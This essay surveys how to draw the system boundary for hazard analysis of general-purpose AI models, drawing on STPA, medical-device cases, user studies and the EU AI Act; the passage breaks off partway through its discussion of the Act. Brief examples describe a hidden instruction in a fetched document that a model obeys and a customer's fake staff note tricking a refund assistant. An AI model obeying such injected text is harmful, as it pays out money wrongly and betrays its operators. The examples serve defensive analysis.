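# Drawing the system boundary for hazard analysis of general-purpose AI models

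## What a system boundary is and why general-purpose models make it hard to draw

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how a product, process or organisation could cause harm. Engineers carry it out before any harm has happened, and makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have long relied on it. The analysts record the dangerous conditions they find, the events that could cause each one, and the requirements that designers and operators must meet to prevent them.

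A hazard analysis cannot cover everything, so it starts by setting a system boundary, the line between what it examines and what it treats as surroundings or leaves out. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method that looks for hazards in how controllers direct and monitor a process. In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) place the boundary among the questions to settle in the first step. They explain that a system is an abstraction, so the analyst has to decide what belongs to it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI models, likewise puts the scoping of the system and its context at the start of all safety management.

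The order matters because mistakes in drawing the boundary are hard to notice afterwards. Anything left outside it does not appear in the finished record, so a reviewer who reads only that record cannot tell that it was left out.

### An infusion pump with and without the nurse

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a rate that a trained user normally programs. From 2005 through 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Two faults described in the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) show what a system boundary does.

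One was a software error, "key bounce", that made a pump occasionally register a single press of the zero key as two, so a rate of 10 could become 100. Analysts who draw the boundary around the device alone have a fair chance of finding this error because it occurs inside the device. The other was a screen that did not make clear whether to enter the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse might type 154, the weight in pounds of a 70-kilogram patient, into a field meant for kilograms. If the drug is dosed by weight, the patient would then get 2.2 times the right amount. Analysts who leave the nurse outside the boundary would find no failure, because every part of the pump worked as designed.

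The FDA later drew a wide boundary in its 2014 guidance to manufacturers, which counts the tubing, any connected network, the patient, the place of use and the user as parts of the "infusion pump system". An analysis of the device alone would miss the use-related causes listed in that guidance, including staff ignoring warnings because the pump shows so many, staff bypassing dose limits that do not fit the treatment, staff entering the wrong concentration for the correct drug, and pets or vermin damaging the pump. A wide boundary takes more effort to analyze, but for a pump that effort is limited because the device has one job.

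### Hazard, harm and risk

Engineers distinguish between these terms but disagree about what counts as harm. Harm is the injury or damage itself. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, limits it to people's health, property and the environment. Writers on AI usually add rights and society. Leveson and Thomas prefer the word "loss", which they apply to anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, including a failed mission or leaked data.

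A hazard precedes harm, but the term has two competing definitions. ISO/IEC defines it as a "potential source of harm", which includes both the drug in the pump and the mains electricity. STPA defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under particular worst-case conditions in the environment. By that definition the drug itself is not a hazard, but "the patient receives the drug at the wrong rate" is. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant. Whether people die after a radioactive release may depend on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, but engineers do not control the wind, so the release should be recorded as the hazard. Leveson and Thomas also exclude any state the system needs to do its work. "Aircraft in flight" can end in a loss, but it is not a hazard because aircraft have to fly to serve their purpose.

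Risk combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC define it in almost the same words, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. In the pump example, the wrong rate is the hazard, an overdose injury is the harm, and the risk depends on how probable and how severe that injury is.

For AI, the choice between the two definitions of hazard affects whether an analyst can identify hazards before drawing the system boundary. A model's detailed knowledge of pathogens is a potential source of harm, so an analyst who follows ISO/IEC can list it while looking at the model alone. In STPA, the same knowledge looks less like a hazard and more like the aircraft in flight, since vaccine researchers need it. The hazard would have to be a state such as "the service gives a usable protocol for a dangerous pathogen to a member of the public", and the analyst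 can't define that state without first deciding what the service includes and who has access to it.

Work on advanced AI has not settled what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises current hazard analysis in the field as inconsistent and too focused on dangerous capabilities. One of its examples is a badly specified goal, which safety researchers have long treated as a hazard, though it is unclear whether it is one in any system or only in a superintelligent system that schemes. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) use "risk source" instead of "hazard", regard the two as essentially the same concept, and profess no strong opinion on which term to use. That is reasonable for a catalogue but less so for a hazard analysis, where the definition of "hazard" determines whether the boundary has to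 be drawn first.

### Models, AI systems and the firms along the chain

The pump's analysts start from a finished product, but a general-purpose model is closer to a component. The definition accompanying *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act describes an AI model of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many different products. An AI system is a working product or service that contains one or more such models. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a chatbot that combines a model (at first GPT-3.5, then GPT-4) with a content filter.

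It is not obvious where the model ends inside such a product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the model definitions define a model only by its relation to a system. The paper proposes a narrow definition, in which the model is the trained parameters plus the architecture, meaning the computational specification needed to run them. It defines an AI system as one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

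Under this proposal, the model includes a small add-on of trained parameters that adapts it to a new task. It excludes the system prompt (standing instructions from the product's builder) and any database from which the product fetches documents. Sun and colleagues are less clear about filters. They allow that a filter with trained parameters might count as part of the model, but elsewhere in the paper they class output filters as system-level components. The second classification seems better, since a filter can usually run without the model.

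Companies' labels do not help much in drawing the boundary. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering. An analyst who uses such a document to define "the model" may include much more than the parameters.

Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a problem lay in a model or in the product built on it. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added elicited the output. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. OpenAI got the service restored by adding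 disclosures to the product, but these did not change the model, which may well have still contained the data.

The chain usually includes several firms, and the names of their roles come mostly from European law. A provider develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own professional work. Between them there may be a downstream modifier, who changes another provider's model, for instance by training it further. Modifiers seldom take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

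A company that trains a model and sells access to it is a model provider. If another firm trains the model further on case law, that firm is a downstream modifier. A software company that builds a contract checker on the modified model is the provider of an AI system, and a law firm that uses the checker for its clients is a deployer. The clients have no role in this scheme, though they would be the first harmed if the checker missed a clause.

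### Why a list of uses runs out

For a pump, analysts can write down every stage of use, from loading the drug to the infusion itself, and look for hazards at each. The obvious plan for a general-purpose model is to do the same with a longer list. Some illustrative figures show where that leads. Suppose a model can perform 20 kinds of task, in 30 sectors of the economy, for 10 groups of users, with 8 different sets of tools such as web search or access to a company's files:

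20 × 30 × 10 × 8 = 48,000 combinations.

If each combination takes one hour, which is very little for a hazard analysis, the job takes about 27 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. A ninth set of tools adds 6,000 combinations and more than three person-years. If the eight sets are instead single tools that a customer can switch on or off independently, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets, which brings the total to 1,536,000 combinations and about 853 person-years.

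An analyst can make such a grid much shorter by grouping similar cases. Summarising contracts for a bank, for example, probably involves much the same hazards as summarising them for an insurer. But the analyst has to judge which differences matter before doing the analysis that would reveal them. The grid also contains only the tasks somebody thought of. General-purpose models can perform tasks for which nobody specifically trained them, so a grid that is complete on the day of release may be missing tasks a month later.

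An analyst can start with the hazards of the whole system rather than with the model's individual uses. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten system-level hazards, and that number need not grow with the number of uses. The number of cases to consider still grows somewhat when the analyst looks for causes, because how a hazard arises depends on who is using the model and with which tools.

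### The decisions that make up a boundary

"Drawing the boundary" is shorthand for at least six decisions. Most of them are easy for a pump.

| Decision | Infusion pump | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The object | The device, or the device with its tubing, network, nurse and patient | The model, a product built on it, the organisation that runs it, or society |
| The uses | Delivering fluids to a patient | The provider's intended purpose, plus whatever misuse is foreseeable |
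| The harms | Injury to patients and staff | Anything from a wrong answer to the large-scale harm that EU law covers under "systemic risk" |
| The assumed surroundings | A ward or a home, a trained or a lay user | The tools, computing power and autonomy the model has, and the skill and intent of its users |
| The period | From design to disposal | Training, testing, use inside the company, release and later modification |
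| Who analyses what | Mainly the manufacturer | Model provider, modifier, system provider and deployer, each for some part |

A system's surroundings are the easiest part of a hazard analysis to take for granted. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though no part of any car had failed. An analysis of the device that assumed the car was on a road would have missed this hazard. A model's provider faces a similar problem whenever a customer connects the model to something new.

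The decisions also depend on one another, and the established methods take them in different orders. ISO/IEC tell the analyst to identify the likely users first, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards. STPA starts with the losses, then moves to the system and its boundary, and then to the hazards. For a pump, both orders probably produce much the same result. For a general-purpose model, an analyst who starts with uses immediately faces the 48,000 combinations, while one who starts with losses avoids them at first, but the analysis then depends heavily on whoever chooses the losses.

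Leveson and Thomas offer a rule of thumb that a system should include the parts over which its designers have some control. The rule works well when one designer's control stays fixed. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can filter the outputs, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. If the provider instead publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, it gives up most of that control, so the rule yields two different boundaries for the same model, depending on how it is released.

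### Missing guidance for modular and reused models

Risk managers in other industries also deal with modular products, but existing standards cover them only thinly, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which reviews the literature on each stage of risk management. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, advise a company to determine its role relative to the AI system, for example as producer, provider or customer. These roles overlap for the most advanced general-purpose models. Microsoft and Google are both producers and providers, and a customer who fine-tunes a model starts to become a producer as well.

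Ziosi and colleagues report that there is only limited guidance on how to draw boundaries in practice for composite or highly modular systems. Some have proposed an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of what has gone into a product, but there is no standard way to list a system's dependencies during scoping or to record who is responsible for the interfaces between its parts. In their assessment, this creates blind spots at the points of integration and weakens accountability downstream.

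They sort open problems into three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a misalignment with or challenge to established risk management, and poor implementation of agreed practices. They place boundary determination in the second type, and attribute their other three problems about scope and context, including how to account for foreseeable misuse, to poor implementation. If they are right, companies cannot close the gap just by applying existing standards more diligently, and regulators and standards bodies will have to supply something new. The classification is their own judgement, and they present their list as illustrative.

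It may be a little too pessimistic about the problem within a single organisation, where the control rule from STPA and the definitions of Sun and colleagues already help an analyst, but it seems right about the problem between organisations. Suppose the contract checker fetches a document from the law firm's files, and the document contains a hidden instruction that the model obeys. The model provider can say that the files lie outside its boundary, and the software house can say that it bought the model as a finished part. Each analysis may be complete within its chosen boundary even though nobody has examined the point where the document enters the model.

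## Choosing the object: model, product, organisation or society

Whether a hazard analysis examines the connection between two parts of a system depends first on which object the analyst chooses to study. Suppose an online shop's website has a customer-service assistant that runs on a general-purpose model rented from a provider. The assistant can look up orders and issue refunds of up to €200 on its own, and a small support team gets a daily report of these refunds. The analyst could study the model's weights (its trained parameters), the product the shop has built around them, the product together with its users, the company, or society as a whole.

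The largest object is rarely the cautious choice, even though each object from model to society contains the ones before it. An analyst who chooses a larger object covers more kinds of failure, but in less detail and usually without the power to change anything.

### The weights alone

The weights are the easiest object to test. An analyst can run benchmarks on them or hire people to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming), and the developer can respond by changing the training data or training the model further. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "upstream" safety. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a product where people will use it. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it handles frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance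 staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work. An analyst therefore has to know where the robot will be used to tell which control matters more.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that engineers can avoid this problem by analysing a component for all its uses at once. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle and both front wheels, or to the rear only. They report that analysing all the layouts is harder than analysing one actual design, even though the motor has only a few layouts.

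Test scores have the same weakness. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) classes benchmark results for fairness, safety or alignment as properties of a component, which are necessary but not enough to establish safety. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) In the shop's case, tests on the weights could show how often the model misreads a refund policy or believes a customer who claims to be staff, but not that the shop's order database runs a day behind.

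The weights are still worth studying because a systematic flaw in them reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it (Singhal, 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*). The provider may be able to fix the flaw once, instead of a thousand deployers each building a defence against the same trick.

### The model inside a product

The shop's engineers can read and change the system prompt, the €200 limit, the filters and the connection to the order database, but they usually can't inspect the model's weights or retrain it. They may not control which version they are running. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this among the ways AI undermines traditional certification, which assumes that the approved configuration doesn't change. If the provider updates the model in March, the shop's analysis from January no longer describes its current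 product.

Evidence from one product also transfers poorly to another. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's performance in a military tanker was enough evidence to add it to the 737 MAX-8 airliner. The subsystem had key differences in the airliner that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A model provider relies on the same kind of evidence when it cites a model's good record in one customer's product to another customer.

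An analysis of the product can catch the late database, but it leaves out what people type into the assistant and what they do with its replies.

### The product with its users

The best evidence for putting users inside the boundary comes from an experiment on medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, chose what to do on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had drafted the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario as an answer key.

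Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had a language model to consult: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
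|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did no worse than the people using models at choosing a course of action, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

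The table shows two separate drops in the success rate. The rate fell by 18 to 32 points between the full scenario and the conversation, depending on the model, partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The rate fell by more than 30 additional points between the conversation and the final answer, because participants often did not pick up the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had copied down every condition the model mentioned.

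The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests to see whether they could have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions matched to the scenarios, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. They also replaced the participants with language models that acted as patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the human ones.

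The participants were not ill, and the three models date from 2024. Newer models may well ask better questions, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current products. The comparison between tests is harder to dismiss. An analyst who had drawn the boundary around the model would have seen excellent scores and no sign of the problem.

### The developer or deployer as an organisation

If the shop's manager pays the support team for closing complaints quickly, the team may stop reading the daily refund report. An analyst has to look at pay, deadlines and reporting lines to find that cause, and needs enough standing in the company to get them changed.

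Kroll and colleagues argue from past disasters that engineers keep overlooking causes of this kind. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, but the organisation did not bring that knowledge together. An analysis limited to the shuttle can find the seal failure but not why the warnings had so little effect, which requires an analysis of NASA.

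One AI example is a model that US health services used to select patients for extra care. The developers used a patient's past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the US spend less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they chose the wrong thing for the model to predict, and they made that choice before there were any weights to test.

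Like other disaster studies, these cases help an analyst decide where to look but provide little evidence of how likely an accident is, because plenty of organisations work in a rush with bad incentives and never have a catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues also decline to consider risks from hypothetical future AI, a boundary choice that many safety researchers would reject. An analyst can take the organisation as the object for those risks too. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, treated an AI company as the system, with the internet outside it, to analyse a model that the company uses internally.

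### Society

Some failures appear only across many organisations. If most shops use the same model, a trick that gets refunds from one will work on the others, and shops may react by making refunds harder for everybody. No single shop can foresee or prevent this.

Leveson and Thomas count government regulation, insurance and the courts among the ways of controlling safety, so STPA can in principle take society as its object. Legislators, regulators and insurers would then be the people who could act on the results. An analysis at that scale would not find the detail about the late database, and they would have no use for it.

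### What "some control" means

The boundary should include whatever the designers have some control over, because engineers look for hazards in order to eliminate them or reduce their effects, and they can do that only with conditions they can influence. The losses may still fall outside the boundary. For example, a customer who never gets a refund may miss a rent payment. The shop has no control over the rent, although it does control whether the refund goes out.

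Control here includes influence that falls short of command. Leveson and Thomas treat air traffic control as a controller of pilots, even though pilots may disobey an instruction if safety requires it. The shop can therefore count its support staff as part of the system, and to some extent its customers, because the design of the chat window affects what they type. The model's training is outside the system because the shop cannot influence it.

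Under this rule, a company could shrink its own boundary by declining to control things, for instance by never asking for the payment logs. It is safer to read "some control" as covering whatever the designers could reasonably control, whether or not they do so now.

### The four steps of STPA on the refund assistant

In step 1, the analyst identifies the shop's losses, which include money paid out wrongly (L1) and customers going without money they are owed (L2). The boundary covers the assistant, the order database, the connection to the payment service and the support team. Two system-level hazards follow: the service pays a refund the customer is not owed (H1), or it withholds one the customer is owed (H2). The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint, so H1 becomes "the service must not pay a refund the customer is not owed".

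In step 2, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who directs whom. The manager sets the refund policy, the support team configures and supervises the assistant, and the assistant instructs the payment service. Payment confirmations, order records and the daily report provide feedback in the other direction. Every controller acts on a "process model", which is its representation of the thing it controls. The assistant's process model comes from the conversation and the order database.

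In step 3, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions by asking how each instruction in the diagram could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways and regard the list as complete.

| How the action becomes unsafe | The action "issue refund" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The assistant does not refund a customer whose return has reached the warehouse | H2 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The assistant refunds an item that the customer has kept | H1 |
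| Too early, too late or out of order | The assistant refunds an item again before the first refund appears in the order record | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, since a single payment has no duration | None |

A refund also has an amount and a destination, so the analyst checks for refunds that are too large, too small or sent to the wrong bank card. Each entry has to name the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because issuing a refund is not dangerous in itself.

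In step 4, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. In the double refund example, a customer gets a refund at noon, but the order record updates only overnight. When the customer asks again in the evening, the assistant reads "not refunded" and pays a second time. The model applied the policy correctly to the record it had, the database updated on schedule, and the payment service followed its instructions. The remedy is a new requirement, for example that the payment service reject a second refund for the same item. The analyst also looks at correct instructions that fail on the way, such as a payment message that gets lost. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could bring about each scenario. In this example, a customer might paste in a fake staff note that says "return confirmed".

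Of these scenarios, an analysis of the weights would probably find only the fake note.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied the same four steps to a real product of about this size, an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to generate much of the material and deliberately looked beyond the usual STPA boundary. They listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Some of the results are useful and not obvious, such as the hazard that the assistant sends hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. Others break the handbook's rules. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing component, but hazard statements should not refer to components. Fifty is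 also several times the seven to ten hazards that Leveson and Thomas recommend. A language model makes it easy to generate hazards from a wide range of losses, but people still have to decide what belongs in the analysis.

### Methods that start from the parts

Two older methods need a more fully specified object. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) needs a list of components with known ways of failing, because engineers work upwards from each component's possible failures to their effects on the system. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) needs a defined process, which a team divides into nodes, such as a length of pipe between two tanks. Each node needs a stated intention so that the team can consider deviations from it, such as more flow, less flow or reverse flow.

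The shop can supply both for much of its product. An FMEA would include the payment connection timing out and the filter letting abuse through. A HAZOP team could take the step "assistant sends amount to payment service" and ask what happens if the amount is too high or arrives twice. That question might well lead them to the double refund.

The weights are harder to treat this way. They consist of billions of numbers that have no separate functions, so an analyst cannot divide the model into component parts. There is also no full statement of what the model should do that a team could use to identify deviations. An analyst can enter the whole model as a single component with the failure mode "gives a wrong answer", but that covers nearly everything that could go wrong with it.

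Leveson and Thomas object to these methods more generally, arguing that breaking a system into parts works only if each part operates independently, behaves the same alone as in the whole, is free of feedback loops, and interacts with others in ways the analyst can examine a pair at a time. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false signals when they unfolded, as engineers could have expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface, although neither the legs nor the software had broken. The models in Bean and colleagues' study clearly failed the second condition, since they performed very differently alone than when participants used them.

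According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far STPA has found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed STPA, so this claim should be discounted somewhat. The older methods also remain good at what they were designed for. McDermid and colleagues point to their use against common mode failures, where several parts fail in the same way at the same time because they share a design. For example, if the shop had a second copy of the same model approve each refund, the fake staff note could fool both copies.

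### PHASE: boundaries around processes

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI as Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). It gives three factors for choosing a boundary. The first is the control rule, illustrated by a firm repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. The second is how much information the analyst has about each part. The third is the goal of the analysis, which existing regulation or company policy may set.

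The second factor is realistic, but an analyst should use it with care. It can lead them to leave out a harmful part because that part is opaque.

Rismani and colleagues developed the guideline through three case studies, chosen to cover different kinds of AI and different roles for people.

| Case | Type of model | Who decides in use | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, Netherlands | Linear regression | A clinician | A meeting with the developers and a published paper |
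| Personalised insulin doses, Canada | Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards | The algorithm | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
| Storyboards for videos | Text-to-image generators | An artist | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

The researchers drew three boundaries in each case, none of them around the model alone. Most enclosed a process, such as collecting the data, developing the model or using the result, because developers could choose the data and the design but reported little insight into what a model had learned and little control over it. In the insulin case, the researchers also drew a boundary around operation, because there the algorithm itself sets the patient's insulin dose.

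The image generators are the only general-purpose product of the three, and they were the hardest to draw a boundary around. "Use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. Rismani and colleagues narrowed the boundary to making and publishing a storyboard, where the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish all offer some control. This made the analysis workable, but it covers only one of an unlimited number of uses.

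Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps carried over to AI. The first needed substantial reworking, and the third hardly any. In the sepsis case, the wider boundary covers hazards that an audit of the model's accuracy could miss, such as a baby dying because a clinician trusts a wrong alert or misreads a correct one. Control can also shift without any change to the software. If the hospital requires physicians to follow the alert, the alert system is directing them, whatever its developers intended. Across the cases, missing feedback between the people who prepare data and the people who train models on it was a frequent cause of trouble. Another, which the researchers consider specific to AI, was a model changing through retraining or wider use faster than its safeguards did.

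The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values affect the result, and suggest that several people repeat the analysis and compare their lists. The case studies show that an analyst can complete an STPA of an AI product, but three cases cannot establish whether the method finds the hazards that later cause harm.

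### Can safety be a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against choosing the model, the smallest object, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that the harm an output does depends on its context, which the model often lacks and which someone with bad intentions can withhold. The model therefore cannot reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a developer who tries to make it do so will block too little, too much, or both.

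Their main example is phishing. A phishing email can be an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so its developer could not stop it from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing ordinary ones too. They make the same argument about biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did, so even a model that wrote only accurate summaries would be useful to a propagandist. They conclude that most defences belong where attackers use the output, as with email scanners. They would keep red teaming, mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

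The central claim agrees with STPA, in which a control action can be unsafe only in a particular context. But parts of the argument have weakened since 2024. A model that also builds the fake web page and sends the emails has far more information about the scheme than one that drafts a single message, though how much depends on its tools. A careful attacker can still split the work into innocent-looking pieces, so the argument holds better for expert attackers than for amateurs. The biological example also assumes that the information is readily available online and that the laboratory work is the hard part. A model that could reliably troubleshoot that work would make it somewhat less difficult, and whether a model can do so is a question about the model itself.

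Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also exclude from it overreliance on flawed medical advice, where they think studying models makes sense. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that they conceded too much on medical advice.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor already allow exceptions, so the dispute is largely about how many there are.

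Dangerous knowledge in released weights is probably the most important case. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over their use. If the weights contain detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the developer has to act before release, by leaving the material out of the training data, trying to remove it from the weights, or keeping the weights private. Society can still restrict laboratory supplies, but the developer doesn't control those. Under the control rule, the developer's analysis of this hazard therefore has to centre on the model and the decision to release it.

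Model-level measures may still not be enough. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts ways to limit what a model can do into three layers: the training data, the weights, and the system around the model. Each layer fails in characteristic ways when developers rely on it alone, so the paper recommends combining all three. When users can download the weights, the third layer is missing or at least optional for them. The paper also lists two problems that remain open for any combination: much dangerous knowledge has legitimate uses, and a model may be able to assemble a dangerous ability from harmless pieces.

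Singhal has since applied the same criticism to developers' safety frameworks, in which companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards once a model crosses them. In Singhal's view, these frameworks, and laws such as California's that require them, put only the model "on trial" and leave out the people who prompted, configured and deployed it. Parts of the EU AI Act do better by this standard because they spread responsibility along the chain from developer to deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems, for example, must use them as instructed and appoint competent people to oversee them. Singhal says the frameworks deliver security, meaning that a model stays within limits its developer has set, rather than safety, which would mean that society tolerates the risk from the whole deployed system.

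The distinction is useful, though Singhal's case is conceptual and draws on the wording of the documents rather than on accidents they failed to prevent. Singhal also accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk. McDermid and colleagues more constructively propose applying the engineering concept of common mode failure to the safeguards around a model. To do this for the refund assistant, an analyst would need the shop's list of safeguards and the provider's knowledge of which ones share a model or training data, and neither company currently has both.

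## Deciding which uses to cover

The shop in the refund example knew what its assistant was for. A provider that sells a general chat assistant, which will attempt almost any task a customer types in, knows only some of the ways customers use it. An analyst can still limit the uses to examine by the provider's stated purposes, the conditions in which the product has to work, or classes of task or hazard that recur across many uses.

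These approaches give the analyst different answers on whether the following use belongs inside the boundary. A provider sells a general assistant to businesses, and its terms of service forbid hiring decisions. A personnel manager at one firm pastes in a job advertisement and the CVs of all 80 applicants, and asks for a ranking. The assistant ranks them, with a sentence of reasons for each, and the manager interviews the top five. Nobody has attacked or tricked the assistant.

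### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

European product law ties safety requirements to what a product is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. The standard a manufacturer has to meet depends on whether it sells the fabric for roads or for dams.

The EU AI Act follows this model. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

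Article 6 of the EU AI Act determines which AI systems are "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. The first is for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under listed EU laws. The second is for AI systems whose intended purpose matches a use case in Annex III, which has 25 points in eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. Point 4(a), for example, covers recruitment and selection.

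Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended purpose, and evaluate the risks that may arise from that purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which is close to the control rule in STPA.

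Foreseeable misuse therefore matters only after a system has been classified as high-risk. If ranking CVs is a misuse of an assistant that is otherwise not high-risk, Article 9 does not require the provider to analyse it, however easy it was to foresee. If it is part of the intended purpose, the provider has to analyse both that use and its foreseeable misuses. Because calling a use intended or a misuse determines whether Article 9 requires any hazard analysis, the analyst can't treat foreseeable misuses as a supplement to the list of intended uses.

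### Paragraph 12 and the empty disclaimer

This gives providers a reason to describe a product narrowly in the legal documents and sell it broadly everywhere else. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft addresses this practice and explicitly names general-purpose AI systems.

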